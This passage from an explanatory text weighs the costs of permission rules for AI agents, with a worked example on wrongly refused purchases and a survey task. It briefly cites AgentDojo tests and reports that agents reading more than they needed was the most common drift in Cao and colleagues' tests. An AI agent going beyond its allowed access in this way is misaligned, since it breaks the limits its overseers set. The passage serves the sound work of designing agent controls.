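Tighter rules also stop useful work. Suppose one purchase in 50 is an unwanted $240 subscription, and each wrongly refused purchase costs the firm $30 in staff time. A rule that stopped every such subscription would save an average of $4.80 per purchase. It would cost more than it saved if it also refused more than about 16% of the legitimate purchases. If the unwanted purchase cost $20,000 instead, the rule would save an average of $400 per purchase, which is more than it would cost to have a person review every order.

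The same rule can therefore be sensible for one kind of action and wasteful for another. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools because AI agents need them to plan. This reduces refusals, but a firm that did the same would have to decide carefully what counts as sensitive, since reading too much was the most common kind of drift in Cao and colleagues' tests.

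The rules also take away some of the discretion that makes an agent worth having. If a firm listed every permitted step for its AI agent, it would have to foresee most of the work, and an ordinary script might then do the job more cheaply. An agent limited to that list also cannot respond to something new. If it finds an intruder in the firm's systems at three in the morning and has no permission to disconnect a server, it can only send a message and wait.

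For the survey, the firm could let the AI agent choose the method of analysis and the type of machine, because a poor choice would waste only a few dollars. It could require approval for anything that commits the firm to pay after Friday or sends customer data elsewhere.
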